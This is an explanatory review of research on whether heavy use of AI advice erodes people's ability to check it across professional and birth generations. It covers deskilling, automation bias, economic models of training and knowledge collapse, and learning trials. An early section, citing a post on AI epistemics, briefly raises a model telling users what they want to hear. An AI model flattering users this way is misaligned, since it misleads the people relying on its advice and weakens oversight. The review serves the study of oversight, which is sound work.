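# The loss of human capacity to check AI advice across generations

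## What the worry is and what it assumes

AI advice means analysis, forecasts, diagnoses or recommendations from an AI system that people act on. A hospital may use it to read scans, a tax office to choose whom to audit, and a government to judge what a rival state will do. To know when the advice is wrong, its users need people who can find particular kinds of error with their own skills, tools and data, without relying on the system they are checking. This ability is checking capacity (some papers call it verification capacity). The worry is that heavy use of AI advice reduces checking capacity, so that each generation can check less than the one before and dependence on AI becomes hard to reverse.

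The worry matters more because AI advice may be very useful. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI forecasters, fact-checkers and assistants could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people make sense of fast-moving events. It proposes that perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) should now focus on speeding up these and other protective uses of AI. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes one such tool, a service that anyone could query like a search engine to get a probability as good as a superforecaster's. Superforecasters are the small group of people with unusually accurate forecasting records.

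Safety would then depend on whether the advice deserves trust, as some supporters of the idea acknowledge. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, a post by an author who signs as Ben, compares society to a ship on a rocky river with a waterfall ahead. Good AI advisers are the navigation system, and "this entire picture depends on the navigation system". Ben says that developers could train away a model's warnings about AI development, or a model could tell users what they want to hear. The person taking the advice might not be able to see either fault. Ben's remedies include testing whether AI systems reason well, which requires someone competent to write and mark the tests.

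Deferring to a machine can be reasonable, but the philosopher Lange (2025) warns against doing so blindly, even when AI is more accurate than human experts, because the systems may contain hidden errors. Somebody also has to establish that the AI is more accurate, by comparing its answers with independent evidence. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has time to master every subject, so everyone already relies on scientists and journalists. This is tolerable because other scientists and journalists can catch the mistakes. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, warn that more autonomous AI could make critical human review of its work obsolete.

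### The five links

The claim that a society could lose its checking capacity and fail to get it back is really five claims joined together:

1. Practising experts who use AI routinely lose skill.
2. Newcomers never gain the skill, because AI does the work through which people used to learn it.
3. The institutions and data sources that support checking shrink.
4. Weaker checking leads people to rely on AI more.
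5. The loss is hard to undo.

Evidence for one of these does little to support the others. To show that experts lose skill, a study has to test the same people before and after a period of routine AI use, and compare them with colleagues who kept working by hand. Both tests have to be done without the AI, since good assistance hides a decline. Studies of colonoscopy come closest so far, but Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, say that lower detection without the AI could reflect changes in effort or in the mix of cases as well as lost skill. They conclude that no existing evidence isolates the mechanism.

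Newcomers have no earlier skill to measure against, so a study has to compare trainees who learn with AI to trainees who learn without it, giving both groups the same unaided test some time later. Hiring figures can't show how well trainees learn. If a firm hires half as many juniors, fewer people are learning, but those few may be learning as well as ever.

Shrinking institutions are easier to observe, because someone can count training places, reviewers, or surveys that a statistical office still carries out itself. These counts are hard to interpret, though. Gan and Gan caution that the number of people assigned to checking does not establish that the needed ability is present, and forty reviewers who all put their questions to the same chatbot may find little more than one would alone.

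The step from weaker checking to greater reliance turns a decline into a loop. It is probably the hardest of the five to test, because reliance also rises as AI gets better and cheaper. A convincing study would compare places where checking capacity fell for some unrelated reason, such as a wave of retirements, with places where it didn't, and measure whether reliance on AI grew faster in the first group. It might not, because people who know they can't judge a piece of advice sometimes pay for a second opinion or refuse to act on it.

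How hard a loss is to undo depends on the years and money needed to restore the skill. The relevant facts are the training lag (the time between starting to train people and their being able to check), whether anyone remains who can teach, and how much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down and people learn by working beside someone who has it. The main evidence here is past cases of lost skills, because AI has not been in wide use long enough to produce such cases.

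Some harm could follow even if part of the chain fails. Never-skilling alone would eventually leave a profession without unaided skill, because even experts who keep their skills retire. If weaker checking does not lead to more reliance, checking capacity may settle at a lower level. And if a loss is easy to reverse, a society can accept it and rebuild the capacity when needed. Only all five parts together produce a dependence that deepens by itself and is then hard to reverse.

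The links depend on an often unstated assumption that AI advice will sometimes be wrong in ways that well-trained people could have caught. People may be unable to check AI advice because their skills have declined or because the systems have surpassed them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article on human control of AI, cites a test of doctoral-level science questions called GPQA. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly; the best GPT-4 baseline scored 39% in late 2023, and the leading model scores about 94% in 2026. Even a fully practised expert would struggle to correct that model by answering the same questions afresh. Practice preserves the capacity to check only where a skilled person's judgement still adds something to the machine's, and it is an open question how far that holds for work that is easier to check than to produce.

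### Deskilling, never-skilling and automation bias

Three different problems can make a person bad at checking AI advice, and writers often treat them as one. One is deskilling, which is the loss, through lack of practice, of a skill the person once had. The World Economic Forum article gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, where the question is at what point the lawyer loses the instinct for spotting a strategic omission.

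Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill. Matt Beane, a management researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives an example in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, an article in Communications of the ACM. Senior programmers work faster and often better with AI, but the same systems can harm younger colleagues, who benefit from working alongside experts. The article discusses this as deskilling, although the younger programmers have not lost skills they once had.

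Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong suggestion, or to miss what it fails to flag, and it can occur without any loss of skill. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports experiments in which people could consult a chatbot while answering questions. People working alone got about 46% right. Accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot gave correct answers and fell to roughly 31% when it gave faulty ones. Evidently, the faulty answers led some people to get questions wrong that they could have answered correctly alone.

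Testing the lawyer without the AI helps to tell the three apart. If the lawyer spots the missing clause when working alone but overlooks it when the AI has approved the contract, the problem is automation bias. A lawyer who overlooks it both times, but would have caught it two years ago, has deskilled. If the lawyer could never have caught it, the problem is never-skilling. The remedies differ. Practice without the AI may restore a rusty skill, but a newcomer needs teaching first. Neither will necessarily cure automation bias, which affects experts too. In research that Gan and Gan cite, training and instructions did not prevent it.

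### What makes a check independent

Human review of AI advice is useful only if the reviewer doesn't make all the same mistakes as the AI. Suppose an AI system gets 5 recommendations in every 100 wrong, and a reviewer who works from separate evidence misses one in five of those errors. Then one wrong recommendation in every 100 gets through. If the reviewer instead relies on a database that the same AI system compiled, the reviewer may approve all five.

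A reviewer therefore needs skills, data and tools that are all independent of the AI. A reviewer who learned the subject from the AI may have learned its mistakes as well. Even a well-trained economist can't check an unemployment forecast if the only unemployment figures left are the AI's own estimates. A second AI system from another company may catch some of the first one's errors, but if both learned from much the same text, they will share some errors, and nobody will know how many without testing them against outside evidence. The same concern applies to organisations. The World Economic Forum article notes that the EU's AI Office must draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates, because that is where the competence is.

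Gan and Gan turn this into a procedure. An organisation first names the error it must be able to detect. It then asks what independent evidence would remain if its usual check failed, and whether the people it has and those already in training could keep detecting the error until help arrived. How many such people to hold in reserve is calculated separately. Naming the error is useful because it replaces a claim too vague to be false, such as "our staff can check the AI", with one that anyone can test, such as "our staff can find a wrong dose in a prescription without the software".

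### Which generations

"Generation" has two meanings in this subject. A professional generation is a cohort of trainees in one occupation, such as the radiologists who qualify this year or the programmers who started work after coding assistants arrived. A birth generation is everyone who grew up in the same period. Birth generations replace one another over decades, much more slowly than professional generations do.

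A profession's capacity to check AI advice can start to decline quickly, and the decline can go unnoticed for a long time. In a profession with forty-year careers and steady recruitment, ten years of trainees who never learned to work unaided make up the most junior quarter of the staff. Senior staff still catch the errors, so the profession's overall record may look much the same. Problems appear as those seniors leave, and by then the people who should replace them as teachers never learned to work unaided themselves.

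A loss across birth generations would also affect voters, schoolteachers and politicians, and would weaken the general knowledge that lets people outside a profession notice when its claims make no sense. Direct evidence of such a loss cannot exist yet, because general-purpose chatbots reached the public at the end of 2022 and the children who have had them since primary school are still children. The data behind claims about "generations" therefore come from professional cohorts at best, and often from the same individuals over weeks or months.

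### From control rooms to civilisation

The idea is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and aircraft where designers automated whatever they could and left a human operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. She argued that this arrangement erodes the skills operators need to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to its new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After long enough spent only watching, an experienced operator performs like an inexperienced one. Operators also need knowledge of how the plant behaves, which they develop only through use and feedback. And they need more skill than average when they take over, because something unusual has gone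 wrong.

At the time, former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants, and Bainbridge reported "some concern" that the systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". "Generations" here means professional generations. Bainbridge was cautiously passing on a worry and had no measurements of the later operators.

Another of Bainbridge's points applies almost directly to AI advice. If a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for a decision, the human monitor has no clear grounds for overruling it. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, but was less pessimistic about remedies. These include a period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and computers that decide by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even when that is less efficient. The most successful automated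 systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest spending on training. Bainbridge thus identified two parts of the worry, that experts lose skill and that newcomers fail to gain it, and treated both as problems a plant could pay to solve. The paper does not describe a loop or anything irreversible.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, extended the idea from the plant to society as a whole. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell estimates that people have spent around a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and argues that they did so largely because things would otherwise fall apart. That reason disappears once machines keep things running. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes humanity "progressively enfeebled as machines take over the management of our entire civilization", as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Russell assumes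 for the sake of argument that engineers have made machines that pursue human interests. Such machines might even offer to stand back so that people keep their vigour, but exertion is tiring, so people may choose to build slightly more helpful ones. This explains how convenience could cause the decline without hostile or defective AI, but it is an argument from plausibility, illustrated by a short story.

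*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds institutions and a feedback loop to the worry. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought, and that the pressure to do so weakens as AI replaces both. Several of the mechanisms it describes affect human checking. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that don't. Politicians come to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Official decisions grow too complex for people to review, and any review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition", so weaker checking leads to more reliance on AI. The paper argues that the overall loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible".

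But having influence is different from being able to check AI advice. A public could understand that its government's AI was giving bad advice and have no power to change it. A minister with full legal authority over an AI system may be unable to tell whether it is right. So evidence that people are losing the ability to check AI advice only partly supports the larger thesis of Kulveit and colleagues, and their scenario could also come about in other ways.

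*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection has less force against the five links than it might seem, because of what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect AI to take over a task, students stop training for it and firms stop paying for the training before any system can do the work well. If progress then stalled, the AI would still be making mistakes, and the people who should have learned to catch them would not have been trained.

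## Economic models of how expertise and shared knowledge decline

Firms may have too little reason to train juniors, even though a firm that stops will eventually run short of seniors. The economist Gary Becker explained why. General skills are useful to any employer, so a firm that pays to teach them may lose the newly trained worker to a rival. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano, describes how professional firms solve this by having juniors do routine work that covers the cost of their training. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, and so recovers that cost before the associate can leave. If an AI system reviews the contracts instead, the associate can no longer cover the cost of training this way.

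Three recent economic models describe what could follow. Two concern this exchange of routine work for training, and the third concerns the general knowledge a whole society shares. All three are theoretical, and most of the disagreement is about their assumptions.

### Learning from worse mentors

Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, describes an economy in which people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices are identical, but experts differ in skill. Anyone can see how skilled an expert is, but the knowledge behind the skill is tacit, so novices acquire it by working for that expert. A novice who does so becomes exactly as skilled as the expert.

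Each expert runs one project made up of a fixed amount of routine work. Machines can do part of this work better than novices can, and the expert hires novices for the rest. Novices would pay a great deal to work for the best experts, but they have no savings and cannot borrow, because a lender can neither verify nor repossess tacit knowledge. At most, novices can offer to work for nothing, and even then the best experts have more applicants than places. Ide suggests this helps explain why the consulting firm McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of applicants.

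Skill rises from one generation to the next because every expert who trains anyone trains more than one novice. The best experts' methods spread, while the least skilled experts can't hire novices at a profit and drop out. In the long run, output grows each generation by a factor of

(N − I)^θ

Here N is the amount of routine work in a project and I is the amount that machines do, so N − I is the number of novices each active expert trains. The exponent θ is larger when exceptional skill is more common.

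Suppose machines learn to do more of the work, so that I rises from 1 to 1.5. In Ide's numerical example, N is 2.7, θ is 0.5, and machines are twice as productive as novices. Each expert then trains 1.2 novices instead of 1.7, and by Ide's formula output immediately rises by 68%. Part of the gain arises because machines do the newly automated tasks better. The rest arises because novices whom the best experts no longer need go to less skilled experts, who previously couldn't hire anyone at a profit and can now start their own projects.

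So every novice still has a job, but many have a worse teacher. The best tenth of experts used to train 17% of novices and now train 12%. Growth per generation falls from about 30% to about 10%. After one generation, output is still 41% higher than it would have been without the new machines, and after two it is 19% higher. By the third it is very slightly lower, and the gap widens from then on. Ide chose these numbers for illustration, so the timing is only illustrative. The reversal doesn't depend on them, because a permanently lower growth rate eventually cancels any one-off gain.

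The best experts adopt the machines anyway, because most of the loss falls on later generations. Novices might pay to keep good places open if they could borrow, but in this model they cannot. The model also implies that counting entry-level jobs would miss the problem. Researchers would have to track which firms and mentors juniors end up with, and Ide says that studies of AI and hiring have not yet done this. The nearest evidence is a study, cited by Ide, of new economists who entered a weak academic job market. They started at lower-ranked institutions and were still publishing less years later.

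Ide's result can reverse if automation lets the best experts run more projects. In the example, an expert would have to run about 42% more of them to train as many novices as before. That could happen if machines are much more productive than novices and need much less supervision, but not if they are only slightly better, since they would then save the expert little time. It also won't happen if the novices' tasks determine how long a project takes to supervise. A banker whose software builds a financial model in seconds still has to supervise the juniors' other work, and may have no time for a second deal. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits displacement better than expansion.

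Two other cases are more hopeful. Technology that creates new work for novices speeds up growth, because the best experts hire more of them. Automating tasks from which novices learn nothing does not impede the transfer of skill. The harm from AI therefore depends on how much novices were learning from the work it takes over, which probably varies greatly between, say, formatting slides and drafting a contract.

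The weakest premise is probably that AI teaches novices nothing. Ide acknowledges that AI might help them acquire tacit knowledge by providing many examples and guidance on demand, but leaves this for future work. If a novice with a mediocre mentor could learn most of what the best mentors know from an AI system, the mentor's quality would matter much less. That would benefit output more than independent checking.

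Even taken at face value, Ide's model predicts a slowdown, not a self-reinforcing loop, because lower skill doesn't lead experts to automate more. In the example, each generation is still about 10% more productive than the last, and growth stops only if machines leave each expert with one novice or fewer. The model therefore gives a reason to expect skill to spread more slowly than it could have, but not to expect each generation to know less than the one before.

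### When training a junior stops paying

In Ide's model, experts always want some novices. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) examines whether a firm would still want to train a junior. It extends a model from before chatbots arrived, published in *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017). In that earlier model, a firm profits most by teaching a newcomer, for free, just enough to produce about 37% of full output (1/e, where e is Euler's number). The newcomer then works in exchange for the remaining knowledge.

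A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior works unpaid for T years, and both sides discount the future at a rate r. The junior could leave at any time and earn what their current knowledge is worth, so the firm has to hold back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile. Longer training gives the firm more years of free work, but the junior has to start with less knowledge, so the early years are worth less. The firm's profit is proportional to T × e^(−rT), which is highest when T = 1/r. The junior then starts at 1/e of full output.

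AI changes this bargain at both ends. It does the simplest work for almost nothing, so a junior is of no use until they can do better than the AI. It may also make fully trained people more productive, which leaves more worth learning. Garicano and Rayo compare the two ends with what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI

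If the ratio is above e, training takes a fixed time and is certain to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. If the ratio is below e, the firm has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may eliminate the career path.

If a fully trained associate at a law firm produces $300 of work an hour and the discount rate is 20% a year, training lasts five years in the simplified model. Before AI, the firm would first teach a new junior enough to produce about $110 an hour, then continue training from there. Suppose AI arrives and a junior who can just outperform it produces $75 an hour. The ratio of $300 to $75 is 4, which is above e (about 2.7), the ratio of full output to the junior's starting output. The AI has therefore taken over only work below the level at which the firm already started its juniors, so neither the length of training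 nor the firm's profit changes in the model.

Then the AI improves, and a junior has to produce $150 an hour to outperform it. The ratio is now 2, below e. The firm must bring the junior halfway to full output before it earns any return. Training now lasts about three and a half years, and the firm's profit from it falls by about 6%. If the junior has to produce $250 an hour, the ratio is 1.2, training takes 11 months and profit falls by nearly 60%. At that point, a firm with ordinary recruitment costs might stop hiring juniors.

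A ratio just below e is therefore not a disaster in itself. The firm has lost its guarantee, but what happens next depends on how fast the bar and a trained associate's output each change. If AI also raised that output to $450 an hour while the bar stayed at $150, the ratio would return to 3. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo asks "which one is growing faster—the floor or the ceiling?"

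That article uses an older version of the ratio. In an earlier draft, Garicano and Rayo divided the graduate's output by what the AI produces alone. They now divide it by the output of a novice who can just outperform the AI. The two versions may differ if such a novice also works with the AI and produces noticeably more than the AI does alone. A firm that used the old version would then overestimate how safe its training is.

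The premise most open to doubt is that juniors can pay for training only by working. Many trainees already rely on tuition fees, student loans or publicly funded places. Rayo's own remedies are similar: trainees could commit to lower pay for longer after they qualify, governments could offer grants or loans, or universities could teach students enough that they outperform the AI on their first day. All of these cost money, and the first requires a promise that the model assumes juniors can't credibly make. But a profession can recover if it still has good teachers and lacks only a way to pay them.

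Garicano and Rayo's model allows training to end suddenly, which is more drastic than the slowdown in Ide's model, but it has no self-reinforcing loop either. Better AI lowers the ratio, but a shortage of experts does not lower it further and might raise it by increasing what their skills can earn. In the Kellogg article, Rayo warns that society could "start losing knowledge" if the gap closed across the workforce. This is a plausible extension of the model, which describes only one firm and one junior.

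### How shared knowledge could collapse

In the third model, people choose to learn less because AI has made learning less worthwhile. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that a good decision requires both general knowledge, which is shared, and context-specific knowledge about the case at hand. A doctor, for example, needs to understand how diseases work and what is wrong with a particular patient.

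A doctor who works hard on a difficult case learns mostly about the patient, but also learns a little about medicine that eventually reaches other doctors. Acemoglu and colleagues call this general knowledge a "thin" public signal. Each doctor's contribution is too small to give them a personal reason to produce it, but together these contributions sustain medical knowledge. In the model, AI advice is only about the patient. It replaces the part of the work that the doctor cared about, so the doctor puts in less effort and adds less to medical knowledge.

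The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how accurately people know the general facts. It changes from one generation to the next like this:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

E is everyone's total effort, and λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields. Σ² is how much the world changes in the meantime, as new diseases and treatments appear and old knowledge goes out of date. Say the stock X is 4 and Σ² is 0.05. If people's effort adds 1, then 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25 = 1/4, so the next generation also has a stock of 4. If AI leads people to halve their effort, it adds only 0.5 and the stock falls to about 3.7. If effort stayed at that level, the stock would keep falling until it settled at about 2.9.

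Effort then falls further. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that knowing about the patient is worth less to a doctor who knows less medicine, so when the stock of general knowledge falls, working hard on a case brings less reward. People put in even less effort, and the stock falls again. Whether this decline stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it drops.

The critical value is an elasticity of 4, meaning that a 1% drop in the reward leads people to cut their effort by about 4%. Below an elasticity of 4, the stock of general knowledge always settles at a positive level, which better AI lowers but can't reduce to zero at any finite accuracy. Above 4, there are two stable steady states. In one, people know a lot and keep learning. In the other, called knowledge collapse, the stock has fallen to zero and nobody makes any effort to learn. A society that starts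 above a tipping point between the two moves to the high-knowledge state, while one that starts below it falls to zero.

Better AI advice raises the tipping point and lowers the high state, until at some level of accuracy the two meet. Past this threshold the high state no longer exists, and knowledge eventually collapses no matter how much society started with. A small improvement in AI that crosses the threshold can therefore change the long-run outcome from a substantial stock of knowledge to none.

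The critical elasticity of 4 comes from the model's behavior when knowledge is already very low. If the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, which is too little. The value 4 shouldn't be read as a fact about people, because it depends on how the model scores decisions. The model counts a prediction as a success if it falls within a fixed distance of the truth, and a different rule would change the critical value.

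Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity. They expect it to vary a lot. Doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability that push them to maintain their expertise, while someone looking up how to fix a spreadsheet has none of these. They propose to measure it by comparing teams or firms that get AI assistants at different times. This would be useful, but it wouldn't settle whether collapse is possible, because they define the elasticity as the response of effort to the accuracy of AI, whereas the figure of 4 refers to the response of effort to its reward. They also note that such comparisons measure reactions over months, while collapse depends on long-run behaviour.

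They add a second loop of their own, in which AI advice gets worse because it draws on a shrinking stock of human knowledge, and they call this decline the model's most distinctive prediction. In the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues, however, the accuracy of AI advice is fixed. People end up badly off because they can no longer make use of the advice.

The weakest premise is also this one: Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, as with a doctor who can see the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease. That is reasonable for raw information, but much less so for a recommendation. A patient who is told which antibiotic to take, and for how long, gets better without knowing any microbiology, provided the advice is right. The assumption is why people's welfare in the model falls towards zero as AI advice approaches perfection,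 even when the elasticity is below 4. Under a milder assumption, people with near-perfect advice and no knowledge might do very well, though they would have no way of noticing if the advice stopped being good.

### Older experts and AI's own discoveries

The people in this model are all alike, and each makes a single decision about how much to learn. The humanities scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older experts whose main work is passing on what they know. Robbins draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argues that human longevity evolved partly because grandmothers helped to provide for the young. In every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive. Robbins argues that senior practitioners play a similar role for knowledge. They teach because they care about their apprentices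 and their reputations, so they aren't affected when an AI system makes it less rewarding to work out a case for oneself.

Mathematically, Robbins is right that such people would rule out a fall to zero, because their teaching adds a fixed amount to the stock each generation, whatever everyone else does. In the earlier example, if older experts added 0.1 each generation and everyone else stopped learning, the stock would settle at about 1.4, well below the 4 it started from. So a small group of dedicated teachers would make the worst outcome less bad, but preventing a serious decline would take a large one.

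The harder problem is replacing today's older experts, who learned their trades before AI could do the junior work. Ide's model and Garicano and Rayo's both describe how the supply of such people could shrink, and Robbins's argument does not resolve this. If firms stop hiring juniors, older experts have nobody to teach. They therefore provide a floor only until they retire, unless somebody keeps training their successors. Robbins proposes paid positions in which senior practitioners would audit AI output over time and correct it. That would use their judgement, but the auditors would also need successors.

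AI itself might help maintain the stock of general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi think the model's weakest assumption is that AI adds nothing to this stock, and they cite AlphaFold, the AI system whose predicted protein structures any biologist can use. They also argue that AI can make human effort more productive, for instance by helping a doctor turn an odd case into a published report. The evidence clearly supports them on this point.

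Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In an extension to the model, AI generates "synthetic data" that adds a fixed amount to general knowledge each generation. The stock of knowledge can then no longer settle at zero, and the worst case is a low but positive level. Robbins, who wants grandmothers to have this effect, notes the similarity. More synthetic data raises both the stock and the effort people make, while more accurate personal advice still lowers both. In another extension, AI gets better at pooling what people have learned, but the stock still dwindles as advice becomes very accurate unless pooling improves fast enough.

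The synthetic-data result treats AI's advice and its discoveries as independent, but in practice the same progress is likely to improve both, and the result does not settle which effect would be larger. If discoveries grow quickly enough, shared knowledge could rise even while people learn less. Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to work best where a machine can verify the answer, as in games and formal proofs, and worst where checking is slow or costly. Society also most needs people who can check AI advice in fields where checking is slow or costly, such as much of medicine and policy.

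The result is also hard to use for predicting checking capacity, because the stock X includes all knowledge, regardless of where it came from or whether anyone could defend it independently. A society could have a high and rising X, nearly all of it from AI, and still have very few people able to find errors in that knowledge.

### Making AI advice worse on purpose

If more accurate AI advice can leave people worse off, a regulator might want to limit its accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues work out how to do this when collapse is possible. In their model, the regulator "garbles" the AI's recommendations by adding random noise. It first suppresses the advice completely, so that people must work things out for themselves and the stock of knowledge recovers. This phase is unnecessary if society already knows enough. The regulator then allows the advice back, but permanently caps its accuracy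 at the level that gives the highest long-run welfare. An AI less accurate than the cap needs no noise.

The plan works only if the stock of knowledge is still above the tipping point that would exist with no AI advice. Below that point, even a complete ban on AI advice wouldn't bring the knowledge back.

The case for the plan also depends on how Acemoglu and colleagues add up welfare. They average it over an infinite future, so welfare during any temporary period doesn't affect the result. The calculation therefore gives no weight to the patients who would get worse diagnoses during the ban, or to how long the ban lasts. A government that cared about those patients might reasonably choose differently.

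The cap would also have to be set precisely. When very many people pool their knowledge and collapse is possible, the best cap is more than 80% of the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable. Acemoglu and colleagues emphasise that the best policy stays below that threshold, but the margin is small. A regulator who overestimated the threshold by a quarter could set the cap above it, and nobody can currently estimate the threshold.

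Kallel and El Louadi think the idea is politically hopeless in any case. No developer wants to make its product worse, and a country that acted alone would fall behind. An international rule would have to define accuracy, which has many dimensions, and verify it across borders. They concede that rules for single professions might work, because some professions already restrict how their members give advice. Robbins objects to the approach itself, remarking that humans didn't feed their young by "garbling the food supply to force children to forage".

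Garbling the AI's advice is a way to get people to make more effort themselves, which is the right goal, but there are less wasteful ways to achieve it. Bainbridge suggested a period of hands-on control in every shift. Applied to AI advice, this would mean that people work unaided on some cases and get the best possible advice on the others.

Kallel and El Louadi would rather improve how people collect and share validated human knowledge, which always helps in the model and has none of garbling's drawbacks. But the returns diminish steeply. For large communities, the AI accuracy a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge, so going from a thousand people to a million would roughly double it. Better sharing could delay the decline if AI improves slowly, but probably not if it improves quickly.

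### Checking is missing from the models

Of the three models, only the one by Acemoglu and colleagues contains a self-reinforcing loop, and none directly represents anyone checking AI advice. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people know exactly how accurate the AI is and its errors are random and unbiased, so everyone can give its advice the right weight. The AI can't get worse without people knowing. In Ide's model, machines do their tasks at a known level of productivity. Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a junior and an AI system as though the firm could see the quality of both.

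Ide notes in a footnote that people would still need judgement to tell when AI output is reliable, and Rayo recommends teaching general principles partly for the same reason, but neither includes this point in the equations.

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people learn less because learning benefits them less, and as their general knowledge shrinks, the AI's advice becomes less useful to them. A similar loop may affect checking, since there is little point in practising a check that depends on knowledge nobody has any more. But the model doesn't show that weaker checking leads to more reliance on AI. To show that, a model would have to represent how much people trust the advice.

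*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats expertise as a stock that shrinks without practice, and gives each field a value for how much of its expertise comes from theory. Fields with high values, such as theoretical physics, lose less expertise when routine work disappears than fields with low values, such as entrepreneurship. In the model, simulated practice can replace some of the lost experience, but people who once earned money while they learned would have to pay to practise.

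*The Capability Transfer* (2026) defines a senior as someone competent at the tasks on which the AI's output can't be trusted, which is roughly the competence needed to check AI advice. Juniors acquire it only by doing those tasks without help. The supply of new seniors falls as juniors delegate more of their work to the AI, and as the AI masters more tasks and leaves fewer to practise on. If juniors delegate everything, there are no new seniors. A firm can prevent this by having juniors do some of the tasks where the AI can't be trusted unaided, but the quality of that work will be lower. In the model, this is the only way to produce a senior once AI does the standard work.

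## Experiments on what people can do after the AI is taken away

Ide's model assumes that novices learn nothing from AI, and *The Capability Transfer* assumes that juniors become competent only by doing tasks without help. Researchers have tested these assumptions in randomised trials, in which only some people practise with AI and everyone then takes the same test without AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes performance, which is how well people do while practising, from learning, which is the change that lasts after a delay and carries over to new conditions. Practice that feels harder, such as recalling a fact instead of rereading it, often teaches more, so an AI system that removes the difficulty may also remove some of the learning. But a chatbot can also explain a point in five different ways until a student understands it. Theory alone can't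 establish which effect is larger, and the trials have produced conflicting results.

### Trials in which AI users did worse

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. Some classes practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that guided them with hints, and some with only their textbooks and notes.

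Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group during practice but 17% lower on the exam. The textbook group averaged 32 marks out of 100 on the exam, so the gap was about 5 marks. Students with the guided tutor scored 127% higher than the textbook group during practice, but their exam results did not differ significantly from that group's.

The students who had used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the guided tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam. Employers could miss the problem as well, because AI assistance hides differences in skill. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues found in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* that an AI assistant closed three-quarters of the performance gap between adults with more and less education, but a gap remained when people later worked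 without it.

The plain chatbot could have lowered exam scores by teaching mistakes, since it answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time. Scores could also have fallen because students took its answers instead of working the problems out. Bastani and colleagues compared problems it usually got right with problems it often got wrong, and concluded that this reliance was the main cause. Their estimates imply that about two-thirds of the loss would have remained if the chatbot had never made a mistake, although they are too uncertain to rule out a remaining loss of zero.

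*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that accurate answers can do harm. The researchers gave their chatbot, GPT-5, the solution to every problem in advance. American adults worked through 12 fraction problems online, some with the chatbot and some without. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had lost the chatbot solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who never had it. They also skipped more (20% compared with 11%), even though there was no penalty for wrong answers.

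Part of that gap probably came from how Liu and colleagues chose whom to analyse. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people with the chatbot could solve enough problems by copying its answers. This excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Liu and colleagues then repeated the trial, but screened everyone with a short unaided pretest instead. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a further trial with reading-comprehension questions, the gap was 76% against 89%. Across all three trials, they recruited 1,222 people and analysed 1,058.

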